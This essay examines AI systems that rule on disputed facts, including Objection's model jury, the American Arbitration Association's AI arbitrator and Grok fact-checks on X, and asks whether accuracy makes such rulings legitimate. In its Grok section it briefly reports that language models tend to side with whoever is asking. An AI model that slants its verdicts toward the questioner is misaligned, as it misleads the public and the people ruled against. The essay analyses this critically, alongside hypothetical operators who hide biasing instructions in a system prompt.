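# Legitimacy and due process when AI systems rule on disputed facts

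## How AI systems are used to rule on disputed facts

AI adjudication is the use of artificial intelligence to decide disputes that people would otherwise bring to a judge, arbitrator or other human third party. In an AI ruling, an AI model makes or drafts a published or binding decision on a disputed factual claim. Such rulings came into commercial use in 2025 and 2026. The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that administers private dispute resolution in the United States, has offered an AI arbitrator since November 2025. The startup Objection began selling AI verdicts on news stories in April 2026. Large social networks use models to remove or label posts, and users of X ask its chatbot, Grok, whether what they have read is true. Some of the people these decisions go against signed a contract accepting the procedure, while others learned of it from an email.

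In adjudication, with or without AI, a third party hears two sides and decides between them. The complainant disputes a claim or decision, and the respondent has to defend it. Both submit evidence and arguments to a record, which is the material the ruling may rest on. Courts, arbitrators, tax tribunals and the disciplinary panels of football leagues all work this way.

Fact-checkers choose which claims to examine, gather the evidence themselves and publish a conclusion. They may ask the speaker for comment, but the speaker is not a party and has no right to see the evidence or answer it. A rating is a score under standing criteria, such as a credit agency's grade for a borrower, and it doesn't require a dispute. An opinion is an answer to whoever asked for it, such as a lawyer's written advice to a client, which binds nobody.

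Any of these procedures can produce the sentence "this claim is false", and a reader who sees only that sentence can't tell which one did. AI makes the confusion worse, because a language model will write an orderly, confident judgment whether or not anybody heard from the other side. Several of the systems below are borderline cases for this reason. They publish what looks like a ruling, and readers have to examine the steps behind it to see how much adjudication took place.

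### The basic terms

A language model is an AI system that learns from text and answers in text. Its developer, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, first trains it to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous number of documents, adjusting the model's internal numbers slightly after each error. Further training rewards the kinds of answer that people or automatic graders prefer. To use the model as a judge, someone gives it the claim and the evidence and asks for a decision, which it writes fragment by fragment. The model draws on both this input and what it absorbed in training, so if a case involves a famous family, nobody can be sure that the model has no prior information about them. The software also usually picks among the likely next fragments with some randomness, so the same input can produce different verdicts on different runs.

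A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator gives the model before it receives the case. The operator is the organisation that runs the ruling service, and often isn't the model's developer. For example, a startup can rent a model and set it up to rule on disputes with a page of instructions. Those instructions might tell the model to rely only on the numbered exhibits, to choose between "true", "false" and "insufficient evidence", and to cite an exhibit for every finding. In many of these systems, the system prompt is the closest equivalent to rules of procedure, and it is easy to change. Adding one line about how far to trust unnamed sources could change the results in a class of cases without any retraining, and the parties might not know.

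A press council is a body, usually funded by publishers, that rules on complaints about journalism under a published code. For example, the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) covers most large British newspapers. Complaints are free for readers. The newspaper normally gets the first chance to settle the matter, and if that fails, a committee considers what both sides have written and decides whether the article breached the code. IPSO can then order the paper to publish a correction or the ruling itself, and can decide where on the page it appears. Its power comes from a contract with each member publisher. The Guardian and the Financial Times never signed one, so IPSO can't rule against them.

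In arbitration, two parties agree that a private arbitrator, rather than a court, will settle their disputes, usually in a clause signed long before any dispute arises. In the United States, the winner can ask a court to confirm the arbitrator's decision (the award), which then has the force of a court judgment. The court may set the award aside only on narrow grounds, such as corruption, evident partiality or a refusal to hear material evidence. An ordinary mistake about the facts is not enough. People accept this because arbitration is meant to be quick and final, and because they chose it.

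### Journalism: Objection

Objection grew out of a lawsuit against Gawker, a gossip site that had published a sex tape of the wrestler Hulk Hogan. Hogan won $140 million in 2016, and Gawker went bankrupt. The technology investor Peter Thiel, whose private life Gawker had also covered, had secretly paid for the case, and Aron D'Souza had led the legal strategy. D'Souza later founded Objection to "industrialise the Gawker process", as he told Smith (2026) in *New Peter Thiel-backed venture lets anyone fight the press like a billionaire*. In its launch announcement, Objection named Thiel and the venture firms Social Impact Capital and Off Piste Capital as investors. Freund, in *Peter Thiel-Backed "Objection" Turns the Gawker Playbook Into an AI Tribunal*, also lists Balaji Srinivasan as an investor. The service went live on 15 April 2026, according to SAN's *This startup wants AI to police the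 media*.

Objection's first case from outside the company was "Sackler v Baum". Michael Sackler paid Objection to assess a sceptical article about him that Gary Baum, a reporter at *The Hollywood Reporter*, had published in 2021. Sackler is a film financier, a self-styled ethical investor and an heir to Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin.

Objection's *How It Works* says a case must start from one "specific, falsifiable statement", and the company's intake review is supposed to reject vague opinions and rhetorical questions. The statement can come from a news article, a broadcast, a research report or a social media post. Baum's article quotes Chuck Collins, a researcher on inequality, as saying that Sackler was "seeking an identity makeover" through his investment firm, and Smith singles out this remark in describing the complaint. If this remark is the statement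 on trial, it fits the rule badly. It is easy to check whether Collins said it, but whether Sackler was seeking a makeover is a judgment about motive, which documents can inform but not settle.

How the complainant words the allegation can also decide the case. Before Sackler's case was finished, Objection had published two verdicts in cases that it had created itself as demonstrations. One concerned a 2021 CNN broadcast which claimed that the podcast host Joe Rogan had promoted a "horse dewormer", ivermectin, against Covid-19. The tribunal ruled this false, on the ground that Rogan had discussed the human version of the drug, which doctors prescribe, and not the veterinary product. Drop the two words about horses and what remains is a claim that Rogan promoted ivermectin, which could easily have gone the other way. (The other demonstration case was simpler: the tribunal found false a claim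 by the commentator Candace Owens that Brigitte Macron, the wife of the French president, is a man.)

Accounts of Objection's fee differ. SAN gave a minimum of $2,000 and Smith a range from $2,000 to $15,000, while The Intercept's *The Peter Thiel Ally Who Helped Kill Gawker Wanted to Save Journalism* reported $2,500 in one place on the company's site and $5,000 in another. Objection's *Understanding Pricing and How Costs Are Calculated* lists four packages, at $2,500, $5,000, $15,000 and a negotiated price, so the accounts may differ partly because they quote different packages or prices from different weeks. The $2,500 package provides investigators early in their careers. The $5,000 package provides people from journalism, law enforcement or intelligence, and the $15,000 package provides former FBI, CIA or NSA staff and the fastest timetable. Every package except the cheapest includes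 automated replies to social media posts about the complainant, and the $15,000 and negotiated packages also include distribution of a press release. The negotiated package adds "direct founder involvement".

The complainant's money is held in escrow until the investigation reaches agreed milestones. Objection's *Pricing* assigns 70% of it to the investigators whose evidence "materially supported the case determination" and the rest to a platform fee. At the listed prices, the investigators' share is $1,750, $3,500 or $10,500, which roughly matches the launch announcement's figure of up to $10,000 per investigation. The company says an investigator earns the same whichever side wins.

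**The invitation to respond.** Once a complaint passes the intake review, Objection emails the journalist if the complainant has supplied an address, or provides a link that the complainant can post publicly or send by direct message. The notice identifies the article, the challenged claims, and the complainant's interpretation of them. The journalist has 24 hours to respond before the case goes ahead without them.

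Baum received his notice on 21 April, and beSpacific's *Peter Thiel-Backed Tribunal Is Putting Journalists on Trial* reprints the opening of his account of it. A young Objection employee emailed him that "someone has filed an objection against something you wrote" and pointed him to a web page with the case name and a countdown clock. The employee invited him to upload evidence and suggest his own interpretation of the allegation, and warned him that the result would affect his "Honor Index", the company's score for individual journalists. After talking to his editors, Baum replied that *The Hollywood Reporter* believed the article stood on its own and that he would like to write about Objection. Two weeks later he was interviewing the people who ran it.

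Baum answered the email and stood by his work but did not offer a defence, and it is unclear how such a reply affects a case. Under Objection's *What Happens If The Author Doesn't Respond?*, a case moves on to investigation when the 24 hours run out, and a verdict follows whether or not the journalist takes part. Under Objection's *Declining & Default Judgment*, a journalist who declines or stays silent instead faces a default judgment (a ruling against a party who does not appear), provided that the complainant's case clears "a minimum threshold of credibility and strength". If it doesn't, the default can go in the journalist's favour. A journalist who drops out during the evidence stage gets a ruling based only on the other side's material. In each version, the permanent record notes that the journalist was "notified but chose not to participate".

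During the investigation, both sides may submit evidence, and the hired investigators gather more. SAN reported that the company also collects material with its own AI program. Participants can question a document's authenticity, challenge a research method or file counter-evidence, which the company compares to cross-examination. Everything goes into one file, in which original documents count most and untraceable anonymous sources count least.

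One of the company's early cases, "The Public v. Hannah Broughton", concerned a story in the *Mirror*, a British tabloid, about Amazon warehouse staff who allegedly had to keep working around a dead colleague. Broughton had summarised, with credit, a report by another outlet, *The Western Edge*. The Intercept found that Objection's evidence list contained other second-hand versions of the story, including one from *People* magazine, but not the *Western Edge* report on which they all drew. The case page named the investigator only as "anonymous investigator". D'Souza said that a rich person might try to bribe a publicly named investigator, and that the company would publish the name when the investigation ended. This is a single unfinished file, and the missing report might have been added later. But a model that decides on the file can't weigh a document that isn't in it, so the verdict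 depends heavily on an investigator whom the journalist can't identify during the investigation.

The finished file goes to a jury of models, a group of language models that judge the same case, and software combines their verdicts. Smith reported that five models each choose "true", "false" or "insufficient evidence", and The Daily Beast's *Why Trump's Weird Billionaire Pal Is a Threat to Freedom* attributes the models to OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Mistral and Google. So Objection is the operator, and those five companies are the developers. Five votes over three options can split two, two and one, so the rule for counting votes will sometimes decide the case.

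The jury is overseen by a system that the company calls the Judicial-Purpose Transformer (a transformer is the type of neural network inside most language models). Objection's *How AI-Powered Judgments Work* says that this system instructs the jury "to eliminate biases and hallucinations", hallucinations being statements that a model makes up, and that the jury "considers only the evidence before it". These are reasonable things to ask of a model, but an instruction cannot guarantee them because a model carries over so much from training. Anyone who wanted to rely on the claim would need test results.

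Objection applies the civil standard of proof, which it puts at 51%, so a "false" verdict means only that the models rated the statement as more likely to be wrong than right. Objection's *Understanding the Verdict Categories* defines the "false" outcome as a finding that the article contains "false or misleading claims". A challenge to one sentence can therefore end with the whole article labelled "false", even if that sentence is accurate but gives the wrong impression.

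**Publication and effect.** In its launch announcement, Objection promised a public data room, an online archive open to everyone, containing the entire record of each case: documents, communications, the investigators' discoveries and the rebuttals. The help pages are less clear. Objection promises a written decision with reasons, citations and a permanent public record in every case, but its *Viewing the Public Case File* states that the company produces the official case file once there is a verdict "and the objection is upheld". Read literally, this means that a journalist who wins would not get an official case file. After the verdict, either side can appeal on the ground of new evidence, a reasoning error or a procedural irregularity, according to the six-step outline in Objection's *The Process & Outcomes*.

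SAN reported that if both sides agree, the case counts as binding arbitration and replaces a lawsuit. If the journalist does not agree, the company publishes the verdict anyway, without legal force. Dawes (2026), in *Peter Thiel is building a parallel justice system*, noted that the company had not specified what a journalist who lost in binding arbitration might have to do. D'Souza told Smith that the judgments would have the same authority as a newspaper article. That is a fair description of their legal status, but the company presents them as the judgments of a tribunal, which newspapers do not usually do with their articles.

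Objection ran in this form only until late May 2026, when the company took the site down, soon after The Intercept had interviewed D'Souza. The company posted a notice that it was rebuilding "due to feedback" for "an epistemic and primary sourced future". D'Souza told the magazine that customers were asking for more complex investigations and were willing to pay much more for them. *The website putting journalists on trial* (Roush, 2026), published on 12 June, quotes an extract from Baum's finished article in which the company put its caseload at dozens and D'Souza described the verdict on Baum as part of a "soft launch". Smith, who in late April expected that verdict soon, does not report its outcome, and neither does Roush. The only two verdicts with known results are the company's own demonstrations. The company also filled its opening list of cases itself, with challenges to *The New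 York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal* and Senator Bernie Sanders, among others. Objection therefore shows how somebody would design a private AI tribunal for the press, but it provides little evidence of how well one works.

### Arbitration: the American Arbitration Association

The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator handles much more routine disputes, with the agreement of both sides. The association introduced it in November 2025 for two-party construction cases that an arbitrator can decide on documents alone, without a hearing or witnesses. Builders and subcontractors have many such disputes, often over sums too small to justify months of lawyers' time, and the evidence is usually contracts, invoices, change orders and emails.

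The association built the system with QuantumBlack, the AI division of the consultancy McKinsey. They used more than 1,500 of the association's past construction awards as examples, and human arbitrators reviewed and corrected the system's reasoning during development. Past awards are valuable because most arbitration is confidential, so a general-purpose model will have been trained on few of them. They show how arbitrators have decided such disputes, including any habits and errors arbitrators share. Courts hardly ever review an award for factual mistakes, so there is no large body of corrected awards to learn from.

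Suppose a roofing subcontractor claims $40,000 for a finished job, and the main contractor refuses to pay because the roof leaks. Both must first agree to use the AI arbitrator. The subcontractor then files a claim with its documents, and the contractor files an answer, perhaps with a counterclaim for the cost of repairs. The system reads the submissions and writes a summary of each side's claims, the contract clauses they rely on, and the documents that support them.

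The parties check that summary before anything else happens. If the model has overlooked the counterclaim or mistaken a quotation for an invoice, the contractor can have the summary corrected. Courts have no close equivalent, since a litigant normally learns only from the judgment that the judge has misunderstood the case. The parties can confirm that the model has represented their arguments correctly, but the summary doesn't show them how it will weigh an engineer's report against a string of angry emails, which is usually what decides the case.

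Once the summary is settled, the system takes the issues one at a time, applies the contract and the law to the documents, and drafts an award with reasons. A human arbitrator then checks the draft against the record, makes any necessary changes, and signs it. Legally, the award is the arbitrator's own, and the winner can ask a court to enforce it like any other. How much the arbitrator decides in practice depends on how closely they review the file before accepting the draft. An arbitrator who reworks everything loses most of the time and money the product is meant to save.

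The association deliberately started with this narrow class of cases, and at launch it announced plans to extend the service in 2026 to other industries, other types of dispute and larger claims. Construction cases decided on documents alone suit a model unusually well because the evidence is already text, both sides are businesses, and nobody has to judge whether a witness is lying. Good results in these cases would be weak evidence that a model could resolve a dispute over what somebody said in person.

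### Content moderation: removals, notes and Grok

Social networks make far more decisions than any court or arbitration body, but most of these decisions do not require judging whether a post is true. A model that deletes spam or nudity applies a rule to something visible in the post. Posts that break a rule only if they are false are harder to judge.

Suppose a post claims that a named doctor lost her licence for forging vaccination records. An automated filter picks it up or a user reports it, and a model compares the text with the platform's written policies and scores how likely it is to break one of them. If the score is above a high threshold, the platform immediately deletes the post, labels it or shows it to fewer people. Posts with scores in a middle range go to a human reviewer, and those with lower scores are left alone. The operator sets the thresholds, which matter a great deal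 when a filter screens large numbers of posts. If 1,000 posts in a million break a rule, and a filter catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will flag 900 posts correctly and 9,990 by mistake, so only about one flag in twelve will be right.

The person who wrote the post can normally learn of the decision and appeal it only after it has taken effect, which reverses the order of a trial. A more basic difficulty is that the model can detect that the post accuses someone of misconduct but can't check whether the accusation is true unless somebody connects it to the medical register. Platforms have mostly dealt with this by having someone else decide what is true.

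From 2016 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, paid a network of independent fact-checking organisations to rate viral claims. A "false" rating put a label on a post and cut its reach. In January 2025 the company said it would end the programme in the United States and have users write explanatory notes instead, which would carry no penalty for the post. Meta also narrowed its automatic filters to severe violations such as terrorism, fraud and child exploitation, leaving lesser ones until a user complained. It disclosed that it had begun using language models to provide a second assessment of some posts before taking action. In March 2026 it announced that it would use more capable AI systems for enforcement and gradually reduce its use of outside contractors, while keeping people in charge of the gravest decisions. Meta is therefore using AI for more of its policy enforcement, but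 it has largely stopped ruling on whether ordinary posts are true.

The model for Meta's notes was Community Notes, a feature of X. A volunteer contributor writes a short correction or piece of context for a post, with sources, and other contributors rate how helpful it is. A simple majority would let the larger political camp win every time, so X uses a formula that looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. In its basic published form, the formula predicts each rating as

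predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

Here μ is the average of all ratings, i_u is how generous rater *u* tends to be, and f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale that the algorithm derives from past ratings. This scale tends to resemble the political spectrum. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness after the algorithm has accounted for the other terms. If a note is at 0.6 on the scale, and one group of raters is at +1 and another at −1, the algorithm expects the first group to rate the note 0.6 higher than average and the second 0.6 lower because of their positions. These expected differences don't count towards i_n. X displays the note once i_n reaches about 0.40. Most notes never reach that score, so the absence of a note does not mean that anyone has checked the post and found it accurate.

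Since July 2025 X has also allowed AI systems to write notes. Outside developers connect a model to the service, and X admits it only after it has written acceptable notes on trial posts. Its notes are labelled as AI-written, and human contributors rate them in the same way as everyone else's. In February 2026 X added a collaborative form, in which a contributor requests a note, an AI system drafts it, and other contributors rate the draft and help revise it. As in construction arbitration, a model drafts and people decide. But on X the people are a self-selected crowd, none of whom has to read the evidence, and the person who wrote the post is not a party.

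Grok follows even less procedure. Since March 2025, any user of X has been able to tag the chatbot in a reply and ask whether a post is true. Grok processes the post and the surrounding conversation, may search the web and X, and publishes an answer under the post within about a minute. It does not invite the person who wrote the post to submit evidence. No one defines the exact allegation in advance either, so one user may ask "is this true?" and another may ask Grok to explain why the person is lying. The wording matters because language models tend to agree with whoever is asking, which is known as sycophancy.

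This is formally an opinion, and X attaches no penalty to it. But it appears publicly below the post it contradicts, and many readers will take it as settling the argument. It is also the only one of these systems that is almost free for the person asking and answers at once, which is probably why people use it so freely.

The table sets these systems beside a conventional press council.

| System | Who starts a case | Who decides | Who pays | What follows |
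| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objection (as launched in April 2026) | Anyone who pays the fee | A jury of language models, on a file that human investigators put together | The complainant | A public verdict and a change in the journalist's score; binding only if both sides agreed |
| American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator | A party to a construction dispute, if both sides accept the AI process | A human arbitrator, who reviews and signs a model's draft | The parties | An award that a court can enforce |
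| Platform moderation by model | An automatic filter or a user's report | A model alone in clear cases, a human reviewer in doubtful ones | The platform | Removal, a label or reduced reach, with an appeal afterwards |
| AI-written Community Note on X | A contributor, or an AI note writer that selects a post | Human raters, through X's formula | X and the developers who run the models | A note under the post, or nothing |
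| Grok's reply on X | Any user who tags it | Grok | X | A public answer with no formal effect |
| Press council (IPSO) | A reader or the subject of the article | A committee of people | Member publishers | A correction or a published ruling |

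## What legitimacy means, and whether accuracy is enough

Legitimacy concerns whether a decision-maker is entitled to settle a dispute, and it gives people a reason to accept a ruling they disagree with. For example, a contractor who loses a dispute over a leaking roof will usually still believe he was right. If he pays anyway, he may do so because he fears the bailiffs, or because he thinks the arbitrator was entitled to settle the question.

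Legitimacy has two senses, and much of the argument about AI judges comes from confusing them. A ruling is normatively legitimate if people have good reason to accept it, whether or not they do. Perceived legitimacy is the degree to which people think they should accept a ruling. Surveys can measure only perceived legitimacy.

Suppose a football league's disciplinary panel finds that a popular club hid payments to its players. The panel's members have no ties to rival clubs, the club's lawyers saw all the evidence and spent several days answering it, and the written decision addresses each of their points. The club's supporters are still convinced that the league set out to punish their club. The ruling has normative legitimacy but, among those supporters, almost no perceived legitimacy.

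Suppose an association of landlords sets up a free online service in which a language model decides who keeps a tenant's deposit. A line in the system prompt, hidden from tenants, tells the model to believe the landlord's photographs whenever they conflict with the tenant's. Each tenant gets a courteous hearing and two pages of reasons, and most of those who lose think they had a fair chance. Their acceptance gives the service perceived legitimacy, but they would have good reason to reject its rulings if they knew about the line.

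Legitimacy is also separate from accuracy, which is whether the ruling matches the facts. Somebody who settles disputes by tossing a coin will be right about half the time, but nobody has a reason to defer to the coin even when it is right. A careful judge with an incomplete record will sometimes be wrong, and the loser may still have good reason to comply. Legitimacy differs from legality too. Objection can normally publish a verdict lawfully, but that gives a journalist no reason to treat it as a judgment on her work. Perceived legitimacy is easy to confuse with popularity, which is approval of the result. A defeated candidate who concedes an election accepts the result without approving of it. Losers' opinions are therefore the most informative evidence of perceived legitimacy, since winners have another reason to be content.

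### The argument from accuracy

The simplest defence of AI rulings goes as follows:

1. A tribunal that rules on disputed facts exists to find the truth.
2. An AI system finds the truth at least as often as the people who would otherwise decide.
3. Therefore its rulings deserve at least as much acceptance as theirs.

The conclusion depends on an unstated assumption, which is that nothing apart from finding the truth gives people a reason to accept a ruling.

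The American law professor Eugene Volokh made the strongest case for this view in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019). More than three years before ChatGPT's release, he asked what should follow if a program could one day write legal arguments as well as a lawyer. He argued that if a system reliably produces opinions that people regard as sound, they should accept it as a judge, however it arrives at those opinions.

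He proposed testing this with a contest named after John Henry, the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. A program competes against, say, ten average practitioners on ten tasks, and a panel of experts marks the results without knowing which came from the program. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average person it would replace. It doesn't have to beat the best judge in the country, because the courts can't fill every post with someone that good.

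On questions of law, Volokh would name as winner whoever most often persuades the panel, because experts often disagree about the right answer. On questions of fact, he would score contestants by whether they reach the truth. They get recorded testimony, documents and summaries of forensic evidence from cases in which the organisers know what happened, perhaps because decisive evidence turned up later or because the organisers held some back. Some witnesses are lying and others are mistaken. A program that does as well as experienced human judges would at least be a useful adviser, and Volokh would consider letting it decide.

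He calls this last step the AI Promotion. Partners in a law firm check everything a junior lawyer writes until they trust the lawyer's judgment, then make the lawyer a partner and stop checking. Similarly, Volokh sees little reason to keep human judges in charge if they almost never need to change a program's drafts, especially since judges have their own prejudices. He suggested starting with arbitration. A consumer group and a business group could agree on acceptable results for a set of test cases, and jointly endorse an AI arbitrator that reached them. The American Arbitration Association's system has not had this promotion, since a human arbitrator still checks and signs each award.

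Volokh's argument is difficult to attack because it can accommodate many objections. If the objection is that a machine has no compassion, the panel can score the opinions for compassion, and if the program still wins, Volokh would rather have compassionate judgments than a compassionate judge. If the concern is racial prejudice, testers can give the program the same case twice and change only the race of a witness, which they can't reliably do with a human judge. The argument is harder to defend against the objection that the output is not all that matters.

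### Whether a tribunal exists only to find the truth

Respectable authority supports the view that accuracy is enough. Huq (2020) records in *A Right to a Human Decision* that the US Supreme Court has described the function of legal process in fact-finding as minimising the risk of error. But courts also knowingly give up some accuracy for other ends. For example, they will not normally hear what a defendant admitted in private to his lawyer, however much it would help them, because people need to be able to speak freely to their lawyers.

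*The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, by the legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1978), defines adjudication as a way of deciding in which an institution guarantees the affected party an opportunity to present proofs and reasoned arguments. This guarantee distinguishes a judge in court from others who decide impartially. The judge at a livestock show and a baseball umpire must also be impartial and may be public officials, but neither has a duty to listen to the farmer's or the batter's argument. The requirement of impartiality follows from the guarantee, because there is no point in arguing before somebody who has already taken a side. Fuller also used the guarantee to explain why a judge who sleeps through the lawyers' arguments deserves more condemnation than a voter who falls asleep during a political broadcast.

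He also concluded that when people can take part in a decision only by offering reasons, the decision must at least be presented as rational, or the whole proceeding becomes "a farce". By contrast, two farmers who swap potatoes for onions don't have to defend the exchange on general grounds, and a majority vote counts even if the voters can't explain themselves.

By this definition, Grok doesn't adjudicate when it answers under a post on X, just as a livestock show judge doesn't when awarding a rosette. The answer may be impartial and correct, but the person who wrote the post had no guaranteed opportunity to respond. Fuller has only defined a word, and his definition doesn't show that a decision made without a hearing is worthless. Fact-checkers don't adjudicate either, and many of their conclusions are worth believing. But the definition does limit what an operator can claim for such a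 decision. Courts owe part of their authority to hearing people, so an operator who calls a product a tribunal but leaves out the hearing is claiming unearned authority for it.

The operator also cannot usually claim that a hearing is impossible. Fuller thought some problems were unsuitable for adjudication because nobody could argue about them usefully. One of his examples was a bequest of paintings to two museums "in equal shares", where giving the Renoir to one museum changes how much it wants the Cézanne, and so on through the collection. Whether a subcontractor finished a roof is a much simpler question, because there is only one issue and both sides can direct their evidence at it.

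In theory, Fuller's account allows for AI adjudication, since a language model can take in what each side submits and write an answer to it. Whether the model responds to reasons or only to their surface features is disputed. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) argues in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that even a system that accurately predicted a good judge's decisions would do so through correlations between things like patterns of syntax in legal texts. If so, an AI judge would be undesirable in principle, however far the technology advanced.

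Volokh had already answered an objection of this kind with two imaginary machines. Judge Hal applies programmed legal rules. Judge Robby generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against earlier cases. If expert readers find Robby's opinions more faithful to the law, Volokh would appoint Robby. His answer depends heavily on how well past success predicts success in the next case. A correlation that has held in every test may fail on an unusual case, and an observer who sees only the output will get no warning. But a human judge's hunches about who is lying can fail in the same way, so the objection supports harder tests more than it supports a ban.

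### Whether average accuracy is the right measure

Even if the machine is more accurate in tests, that result may not carry over to every dispute. Volokh admits that his test cases would not be typical, since many real disputes never get a certain answer. He asks why anyone should trust the program less than people on those disputes if it does as well as they do on the others. One possible reason is that the organisers would have to leave out the cases with thin or conflicting evidence, and a program may make errors on those that the test could not detect.

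A model can also be more accurate than people overall but less accurate for one group. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 disputes concern people with little about them on the public record. Human arbitrators get 90% right in both groups, so they make 100 errors, 10 of them about the obscure people. A model makes only 80 errors, but 40 of them are about the obscure people. Its overall accuracy is higher, at 92%, but an obscure person's risk of a wrong ruling rises from 10% to 40%. Huq takes uneven errors seriously but considers them a problem of equity rather than accuracy, and he warns that a return to human decisions may reproduce the same unevenness with more errors in total. That warning applies where people share the model's weakness, but the arbitrators in this example are equally accurate for both groups.

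The more basic difficulty is that no decision-maker can be more accurate than the record allows. Huq retells the data scientist Cathy O'Neil's account of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas resident who could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious official looked into it. A better algorithm using the same faulty data would probably have made the same mistake. The person affected is often the only one who knows that a record is wrong, so hearing from them is a way of finding the truth. Testing a model on completed files does not reveal errors that arise because nobody asked the person affected.

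### Whether people need a human judge

Decades of research on how people react to losing conflict with the unstated assumption that truth is all that makes a ruling acceptable. In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker argued that people in a dispute want control over how their case is presented, partly because it gives them some influence over the result. The psychologist Tom Tyler and others later showed that people are more willing to accept a decision against them if they think the procedure was fair. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reviews this work and explains that being heard also matters to people, whether or not it helps them win, because it acknowledges them as members of the community whose views count. Openly stated reasons also help people accept a decision, especially those who lose. Some of this evidence is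 contested. Huq notes that the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep have challenged the claim that fair treatment makes people more likely to obey the law afterwards.

All of this concerns perceived legitimacy, which matters because a system for settling disputes settles few of them if the losers ignore its rulings. A defender of accuracy can reply that losers who resent a correct ruling are at fault, but Volokh concedes that public rejection may be reason enough to refuse AI judges, even if the public is being irrational. He expects opinion to soften with familiarity, as it did over in vitro fertilisation, which Americans opposed by 62% to 26% in a 1969 poll and supported by 60% to 28% in 1978. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, an essay on Huq's article, likewise suggests that the current preference for human decisions may fade.

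European law goes further and gives people some protection against machine decisions as such. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, creates a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Huq looked for a principle to justify such a right and found none. Accuracy doesn't justify it, because machines often make fewer errors on tasks that both can perform. A right to take part in person doesn't either, since most criminal defendants take part through a lawyer. The appeal to dignity depends on a person treating you with more respect than a machine does, and Huq thinks the reverse may well be true when a hurried official judges you in a few minutes and may dislike you. He adds that most defendants already find court procedure as baffling as an algorithm.

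He takes most seriously the argument from Catherine Taylor's case, that a human reviewer can consider facts only the affected person knows. His main answer is that human review for everybody could do the population overall more harm than good. He would replace the right to a human decision with a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court.

Huq's conclusion applies only partly to AI rulings. He wrote about government decisions made in large numbers from plentiful past data, such as bail and welfare, and he expressly excluded many of the matters that civil and criminal trials decide. His article also predates language models that can read a letter of complaint. Taylor needed somebody to understand her correction and act on it, and in 2020 that had to be a person. Her case therefore supports a right to be heard more strongly than it supports requiring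 that a human do the hearing.

Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the right to a human decision has failed to secure either accuracy or dignity, and calls for legal mechanisms that foster human agency by more than putting a person somewhere in the process. By contrast, Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object to the common premise that human judgment is so poor that machines are bound to improve on it. They argue that decisions about people involve special moral and emotional considerations. This argument has more force in factual disputes that require a good deal of moral judgment, such as whether a reporter misled her readers, than in those that require little, such as whether an invoice was paid.

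### Experiments on "robot judges"

Chen and colleagues tested public opinion in two experiments. In September 2020 they recruited 1,710 people, chosen to match the US population, and gave each one a short story about John Smith. John was either in arbitration seeking a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudge on the lens, asking for bail, or awaiting sentence for manslaughter. He lost in every version. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether an outsider could follow how the decision was made. In the algorithm's hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. In March 2021 the researchers repeated the experiment with 5,086 people, using only the bail story.

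| Change to the procedure | Effect on fairness rating, 2020 | Effect on fairness rating, 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| John has a hearing | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| An outsider can follow the decision | +0.305 | +0.295 |

All six effects were statistically significant. People rated the algorithm about half a point lower than the human, but a hearing still improved its rating. In the second experiment, the algorithm's average rating rose from about 4.1 without a hearing to 4.3 with one, while the human's rose from 4.6 to 4.9. An algorithm that held a hearing and gave a decision people could follow was rated about as highly as a human who did neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting", and it may matter a great deal where the realistic alternative is an official who decides from documents alone and gives no explanation.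 The algorithm still rated lower than a human judge who also held a hearing.

The researchers also estimated how much different beliefs contributed to the gap. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of it, beliefs about thoroughness for 27%, beliefs about whether the decision-maker understood John's perspective for 12%, and beliefs about whether John had felt able to voice his arguments for only 2%. If this is right, much of the resistance to AI judges should shrink as people come to believe that the judges are accurate. But the estimate relies on a strong assumption that the researchers could not check. It could be wrong if, for example, people who simply dislike the idea of a robot judge give it low marks for everything, including accuracy.

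When a human decided, the procedure in the camera case averaged about 3.6, against 4.6 for bail and 5.0 for sentencing. The difference between the stories was larger than the difference between human and machine. The researchers did not set out to test this, but it is especially relevant to commercial AI rulings. People may distrust private arbitration whoever conducts it, as Chen and colleagues suggest, or participants may have thought John deserved his refund.

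These were reactions to someone else's hypothetical defeat, collected before most people had used a language model. In a later experiment by Fine and colleagues, 1,800 participants preferred judges who relied on their own expertise alone, which points in a similar direction. *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (Zhang and Xu, 2025) cites the experiment in its overview of AI in the courts.

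### How a rigged procedure can seem fair

In Chen and colleagues' stories, John lost whether or not he had a hearing, and participants had no evidence that anything he said made a difference. The hearing still raised their ratings. Earlier research found the same effect in people who were directly affected. In 1990 the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley gave students a task with a work target and let some of them comment only after the target was fixed, when their comments could no longer change it. Those students rated the procedure as fairer than did students who had no chance to comment.

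So an operator can increase perceived legitimacy without improving its decisions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this risk, describing long hearings that never affect the outcome and soothing explanations that are untrue. They cite the psychologist Robert MacCoun's warning that people may suffer from "false consciousness" about procedures that work against them. Language models make this kind of deception easier. The landlords' deposit service could let every tenant talk for an hour, thank them by name and address each of their points fluently, while the hidden line about photographs still decided the case. Tenants could then report in a survey that they were satisfied because they had been deceived about how their cases were decided.

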